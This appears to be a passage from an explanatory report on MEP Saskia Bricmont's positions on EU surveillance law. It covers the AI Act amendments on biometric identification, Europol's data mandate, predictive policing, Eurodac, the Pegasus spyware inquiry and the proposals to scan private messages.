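Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Greens/EFA voted 35 to 2, with 9 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Bricmont's own vote is unknown. In the debate, the Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, but both groups welcomed a new ban on apps that undress people in pictures.

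That ban is one of two that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added to Article 5. The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Neither changes the grounds on which police may identify people in real time.

The new timetable does affect searches of recordings. Under the May deal, as described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and law enforcement apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These include the duty to seek authorisation for retrospective searches, so the amendment almost certainly delays that duty by 16 months. For systems already in use, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030.

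The delay also makes it unclear whether police must complete a fundamental rights assessment before a live search, because that assessment is a duty for high-risk systems. Article 5 separately makes it a condition of authorisation, and it would be odd for the late start of a different article to weaken that safeguard. Until a court decides, a government could still argue that the assessment is not yet required.

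The difference between live and recorded searches matters most at demonstrations. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law, aimed at Budapest Pride, that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. In November 2026 the French justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that the authorities would use it to identify participants in protests under way at the time, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026). The digital rights group wants an outright ban and rejects any attempt to improve the legal framework.

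Taking part in a protest is not a ground for live identification under Article 5, so police who scanned a march to find out who was there would break the law. If they film the march and run the faces through a database the next day, Article 5 does not apply. Article 26(10) prohibits untargeted searches of recordings that have no link to an offence, but the amendments appear to have moved its start to December 2027. Until it applies, protesters have to rely on data protection law, national law and the courts.

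## Police databases, border controls and spyware

Bricmont made few statements of her own about the AI Act but many about Europol. She was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur for the reform of Europol's mandate, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and the Parliament approved in May 2022. She had the same role on Eurodac, the EU database of biometric data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants, and coordinated her group's work in the inquiry into spyware.

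### Europol's large datasets

National police forces send files to Europol, which cannot make arrests itself, and its analysts look for links between them. If Spanish police seize one smuggler's phone and Dutch police seize another's, each force may have evidence about half of the same network without knowing it. The law let Europol process data only on certain kinds of people, such as suspects, witnesses, victims and their contacts. But the files grew, and police increasingly sent whole datasets that included people with no established link to a crime.

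In 2019 Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, sought advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. The EDPS concluded in September 2020 that Europol was exceeding its mandate. In January 2022 it gave Europol a year to sort the data it already held and six months to sort each new dataset, according to Bertuzzi's *EU institutions bolster Europol's mandate for data-crunching activities* (2022). Europol would have to delete any data it could not tie to the permitted categories.

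Four weeks later, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on a law that largely undid this order. The law extends the six-month period to as much as three years. A transitional clause also lets member states ask Europol to apply the new rules to data it already holds.

The reform also lets Europol receive personal data directly from private companies, as the European Parliament's *Strengthening Europol's mandate* (2022) explains. A platform that finds users in several countries sharing pictures of child abuse may not know which police force to tell. Europol can now take the data, work out which countries are involved and pass it to their police. It can also use personal data to train and test algorithms for police work.

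In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), the European Commission first argued that criminals exploit new technology. National forces cannot find cross-border links in data they don't have. Jürgen Ebner, Europol's deputy director, added that national police had collected the data lawfully and that complex investigations often take more than six months.

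Ebner's last point is weaker than it sounds, because the six-month limit was a deadline for sorting data, and Europol could keep data on a suspect after that. His argument that very large datasets take longer to sort is stronger. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, feared that police forces would use Europol as a "clearing house" for data that their own national laws no longer let them keep.

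### Bricmont's amendments on Europol

When the Commission presented its Europol proposal, Bricmont called police cooperation crucial but said the plan was "just meant to legalise illegal practices", in the Greens/EFA press release *Europol reform and counter-terrorism agenda must protect people, preserve rights*. She thought it premature to expand Europol's mandate when no one had properly evaluated the old one. Breyer attacked facial recognition in the same press release, but Bricmont asked for specific safeguards for biometric data.

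The amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2020/0349(COD)* show in more detail what she wanted. The table compares some of them with the Commission's proposal and the final law.

| | Commission's proposal | Bricmont's amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting new datasets | One year, longer if the EDPS agrees | No other use of the data until Europol has sorted it | Up to three years |
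| Companies' data | Europol may receive and analyse it | Only to establish which country is responsible | Europol may receive and analyse it |
| Training algorithms | Personal data allowed | Anonymised data only | Personal data allowed, with safeguards |
| Alerts in the Schengen police database | Europol enters them itself | Europol proposes them to member states | Europol proposes them to member states |
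| Fundamental rights officer | None | Independent, recommended by an outside forum | Chosen from Europol's staff on its director's nomination |

One amendment referred directly to the AI Act, then still a draft. If Europol's data protection and fundamental rights officers thought a research project might produce a high-risk AI system, Europol would have to drop the project unless both the EDPS and a group of national and European parliamentarians explicitly approved it. This would have been a stronger check than the AI Act provides, because the Act generally exempts research and development before a system goes into use. Bricmont also wanted independent experts to audit each tool before and after deployment, to make sure it did not discriminate or contribute to mass surveillance.

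Bricmont's amendment allowed Europol to use biometric data where strictly necessary and proportionate, but prohibited selecting a group of people solely on the basis of such sensitive data. This was much more permissive than the ban on live facial recognition that her group wanted, but it applied to files that police already hold on particular people, whereas the ban concerned cameras that scan everyone.

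Bricmont was unhappy with the result. In Agence Europe's *Europol's new mandate welcomed by EPP and Renew Europe*, she said that the agency would be able to override the EDPS's order and that this would undermine the supervisor's authority. She welcomed the fundamental rights officer and a new consultative forum, which she and her group had won, but thought them insufficient. She told Bertuzzi that the officer would lack independence. She also complained that other groups' negotiators had accepted terms that did not match what their coordinators had said in a hearing that morning.

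Zarzalejos, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, defended the deal in the European Parliament's *Parliament backs giving more powers to Europol, but with supervision*, pointing to its "enhanced system of safeguards". The EDPS still oversees Europol's data processing and people can ask to see the data held on them, but these safeguards mostly apply after Europol has received the data. For files from countries outside the EU, the Commission had proposed letting the EDPS judge whether a dataset was disproportionate or violated fundamental rights. Under the final text, Europol makes that judgement and only has to inform the EDPS.

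The Parliament approved the law by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions. EDRi called it "a massive and uncontrolled expansion of Europol's powers", Paulic reports in *European Parliament confirms Europol's new tasks in processing large volumes of data*. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional clauses, but the court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023, as Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2023/2169(DEC)* records. The court therefore never decided whether the clauses were lawful.

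### Predictive policing

The campaign group Fair Trials warned during the Europol negotiations that the agency's data also feeds predictive policing tools. The group argued that these tools could discriminate by race, nationality or social class and conflict with the presumption of innocence.

The AI Act bans only some predictive policing. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police could not, for example, use AI to score a man's risk of offending from only his age, address, nationality and debts. The ban does not cover software that helps an officer assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

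Because of the word "solely", a police force could add a fact about the man's conduct to the score and argue that the ban no longer applies. The system would then usually count as high-risk, and would be subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight rather than prohibited. The courts would have to decide how much such a fact must contribute to the score.

The ban also does not cover most predictions about places. The Parliament's June 2023 text would have also banned predictive policing based on location or past offences, but the negotiators dropped this. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police detect 10 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the second more. Software trained on these records would rate the second district as twice as dangerous and recommend more patrols there. Those patrols would find more offences and seem to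 confirm the forecast, even though the software had not profiled anyone.

Supporters of such tools can answer that police have to decide where to patrol, and that an officer's hunch may be just as biased and harder to check. This argument is fair when applied to burglary, which victims usually report wherever police patrol, but much weaker for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

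There is no known statement by Bricmont on the AI Act's rules on predictive policing. Nor is there one on its treatment of migration.

### Borders and Eurodac

At the border, the AI Act mostly regulates systems that campaigners wanted it to ban. Migration authorities may use AI lie detectors, software that estimates the risk that a traveller will migrate irregularly, and tools that help officials examine asylum claims. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, but the public cannot see their entries in the EU database, as with police systems. The Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools, and border control areas do not count as public spaces under the ban on live identification.

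The Act is also lenient on the EU's own large databases, which include Eurodac, the visa database and the Schengen police database. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI components that go into use in them before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. The delay can be defended on practical grounds, because these databases connect dozens of national authorities and cannot easily be switched off for rebuilding. But the people recorded in them are often foreigners who know little about EU law and are among the least likely to challenge a wrong result.

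Bricmont had tried to limit Eurodac itself. It began as a fingerprint database used to decide which country should handle an asylum claim, and covered people aged 14 and over. The Commission wanted to add facial images, lower the age to six and use the database more widely to control irregular migration. Governments wanted to count people rather than applications and to see when someone moved from one member state to another. Supporters of the lower age said it would help authorities find missing children.

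Parltrack's *78 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2016/0132(COD)* lists her proposals, which would set the general minimum age for taking biometric data at 18 and prohibit any force or coercion. Authorities could take biometric data from children aged six or older only to protect and identify missing children and victims of trafficking, and would have to record their reasons. She also proposed deleting a flag for people who might threaten internal security. Another amendment would prohibit using Eurodac's statistics in any algorithm within the EU's large home affairs databases. None of the amendments whose wording Parltrack shows would remove facial images as such.

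The exception for children is hard to apply because authorities rarely know in advance which child will disappear. If they wait for signs of trafficking, they may have no fingerprints to compare later. But treating every unaccompanied child as at risk would mean collecting data from many of the children the higher age limit was meant to spare.

The law adopted in 2024 largely reflects what the governments wanted. It requires fingerprints and facial images from the age of six and keeps a security flag, with conditions. It allows proportionate coercion of a child as a last resort if other EU or national law permits it. The new rules have applied since June 2026.

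In November 2023 the Commission proposed a further Europol law, file 2023/0438, on migrant smuggling and human trafficking. The proposal aimed to strengthen Europol's anti-smuggling centre, have national forces send the agency more information and support its use of biometric data. The Commission argued, much as it had in 2020, that smuggling networks cross borders while each police force sees only part of them. No statement by Bricmont on this file is known.

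When Magnus Brunner, the home affairs commissioner, presented his priorities for Europol's next mandate to LIBE, Bricmont said that cross-border work on databases must go ahead "without undermining data protection safeguards", according to Agence Europe's *Magnus Brunner unveils four strategic priorities for Europol's next mandate*. By contrast, Fabrice Leggeri, a French member of the far-right Patriots for Europe group, asked for Europol to be freed from excessive regulation and worried that the EDPS might stop it from cooperating with other bodies.

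### The Pegasus inquiry

The Parliament set up its spyware inquiry after journalists and researchers revealed in 2021 that governments had used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO, against journalists, lawyers and politicians. Members held hearings and travelled to Israel, Poland, Greece, Cyprus, Hungary and Spain.

Bricmont set out her main argument in *Listening in on the lives of others*, a Social Europe article she wrote while the inquiry was under way. She wrote that Spain, Poland, Hungary and Greece had all used spyware on opponents, lawyers, activists or journalists, and had all invoked "national security". The EU has no common definition of the term, so each government decides what it covers. A government can therefore cite national security to refuse questions about whether it is really at stake. Bricmont accepted that security was a legitimate aim, but argued that a state that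 uses it to block scrutiny can no longer call itself democratic.

She had seen this resistance first-hand. Polish authorities refused to receive the delegation. In Greece, the members met a minister but never learned why the intelligence service had spied on Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader and fellow MEP. Bricmont wrote that hardly any member state had answered the committee's written questions. A transcript in *Die EU muss handeln und Staatstrojaner kontrollieren*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, mentions answers from Cyprus, Belgium, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland, and a joint reply from the Council.

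A government's silence does not prove that it spied for political reasons, because an intelligence service watching a suspected foreign agent can't explain why in a public hearing. The governments could also invoke the treaty rule behind the AI Act's national security exemption. But this doesn't explain why an independent judge could not examine the reasons for the surveillance in private.

The Commission told the committee that it could only invite governments to investigate. Bricmont thought it risky to ask authorities to investigate their own illegal practices, and wanted the Commission to investigate together with Europol. Less than a year earlier, she had criticised Europol's new powers. She had objected to weak oversight and to how Europol collects and keeps data, but had supported police cooperation throughout, so the two positions are compatible.

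The Parliament adopted its recommendations in June 2023. Governments should use spyware only in exceptional cases and for a limited time, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware*. In Social Europe's *After the Pegasus inquiry*, Bricmont listed others:

- special protection for lawyers and certain other professions
- a duty to tell people afterwards that they had been under surveillance, including bystanders whose data the spyware had swept up
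- an EU laboratory where anyone living in the EU could have a phone checked
- a power for the Commission to assess whether a government had met the conditions for using spyware

In her earlier article she had asked for a framework "for the banning of spyware", but now she defended its conditional use. She expected the conditions to work as a moratorium in practice and to rule out products like Pegasus. She also cited a case in her own country, where someone had infected the phones of Belgian police officers and magistrates, including Michel Claise, a judge who had led a major corruption investigation.

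The recommendations are not binding, and only the Commission can propose a law to carry them out. The Commission drafted a reply saying that national security did not free governments from EU privacy law, but no general law on spyware followed. In March 2025, after researchers found that spyware from the company Paragon had been used against people in Italy, Bricmont said in Greens/EFA's *Paragon* that the Commission "has not taken a single step".

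That criticism was slightly too harsh, because the European Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024, restricts the use of spyware against journalists. But the Commission had proposed the Act before the inquiry ended, and it allows exceptions and does not protect opposition politicians or lawyers.

In July 2026 the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that Pegasus spyware had infected Stelios Kouloglou's phone in October 2022 and March 2023. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026) notes that he was a substitute member of the inquiry at the time. TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU's own spyware investigator* reported that nobody had publicly identified the attacker and that most of the inquiry's recommendations remained unanswered.

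### Scanning private messages

Bricmont is shadow rapporteur for a proposed directive, 2024/0035, one of two easily confused EU proposals on child sexual abuse. It defines crimes and penalties and does not require anyone to scan messages. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*. Renew Europe (2026) announced that negotiators reached a deal with the governments in June 2026 that makes it a crime throughout the EU to possess or distribute manuals on how to abuse children.

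The other proposal is a regulation on detecting child sexual abuse material, which opponents call "Chat Control". The Commission's original 2022 version would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages. Companies can compare pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which rarely produces false matches. They can also use AI to look for new images and for adults grooming children, but this is much less reliable. If AI scanned a billion harmless pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false alerts daily.

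End-to-end encryption raises a further problem, because only the sender and the recipient can read the message. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, argues in *Online child sexual abuse* that software can stop known images before they enter an encrypted chat. Opponents reply that software which checks a picture on someone's phone is still reading private correspondence, and that a government could later extend it to other material. The blogger That Privacy Guy, who survived child abuse, argues in *Chat Control the 415 who failed you* that victims need confidential messages too, and says he would not have found the courage to come forward without them.

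A temporary rule that let companies scan voluntarily was due to end on 3 April 2026. Writing for the IWF, Sexton (2026) warned in *Europe is about to make it illegal to protect children online* that companies would lose the legal right to search their own platforms. In mid-July, the EPP Group still described a "current legal gap" in *No time to lose* (2026).

Bricmont spoke in the Parliament's debate on online child abuse on 11 March 2026, but she has no known statement on message scanning. In the same debate Irena Joveva, a Slovenian liberal, opposed mass scanning and objected to the suggestion that its critics were defending abusers, according to her *Blank intrusion into everyone's private communications on the internet* (2026).

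Bricmont's biography at Social Europe describes human rights, and children's rights in particular, as the common thread of her political work. That commitment could lead her to support or oppose the scanning of private messages. On Eurodac, she accepted taking young children's biometric data to protect them, if officials recorded a reason. On Europol, she tabled an amendment to stop the agency from intercepting private communications. Both positions would be consistent with searching suspects' messages but not everyone's, though neither amendment covers what a messaging company may do.
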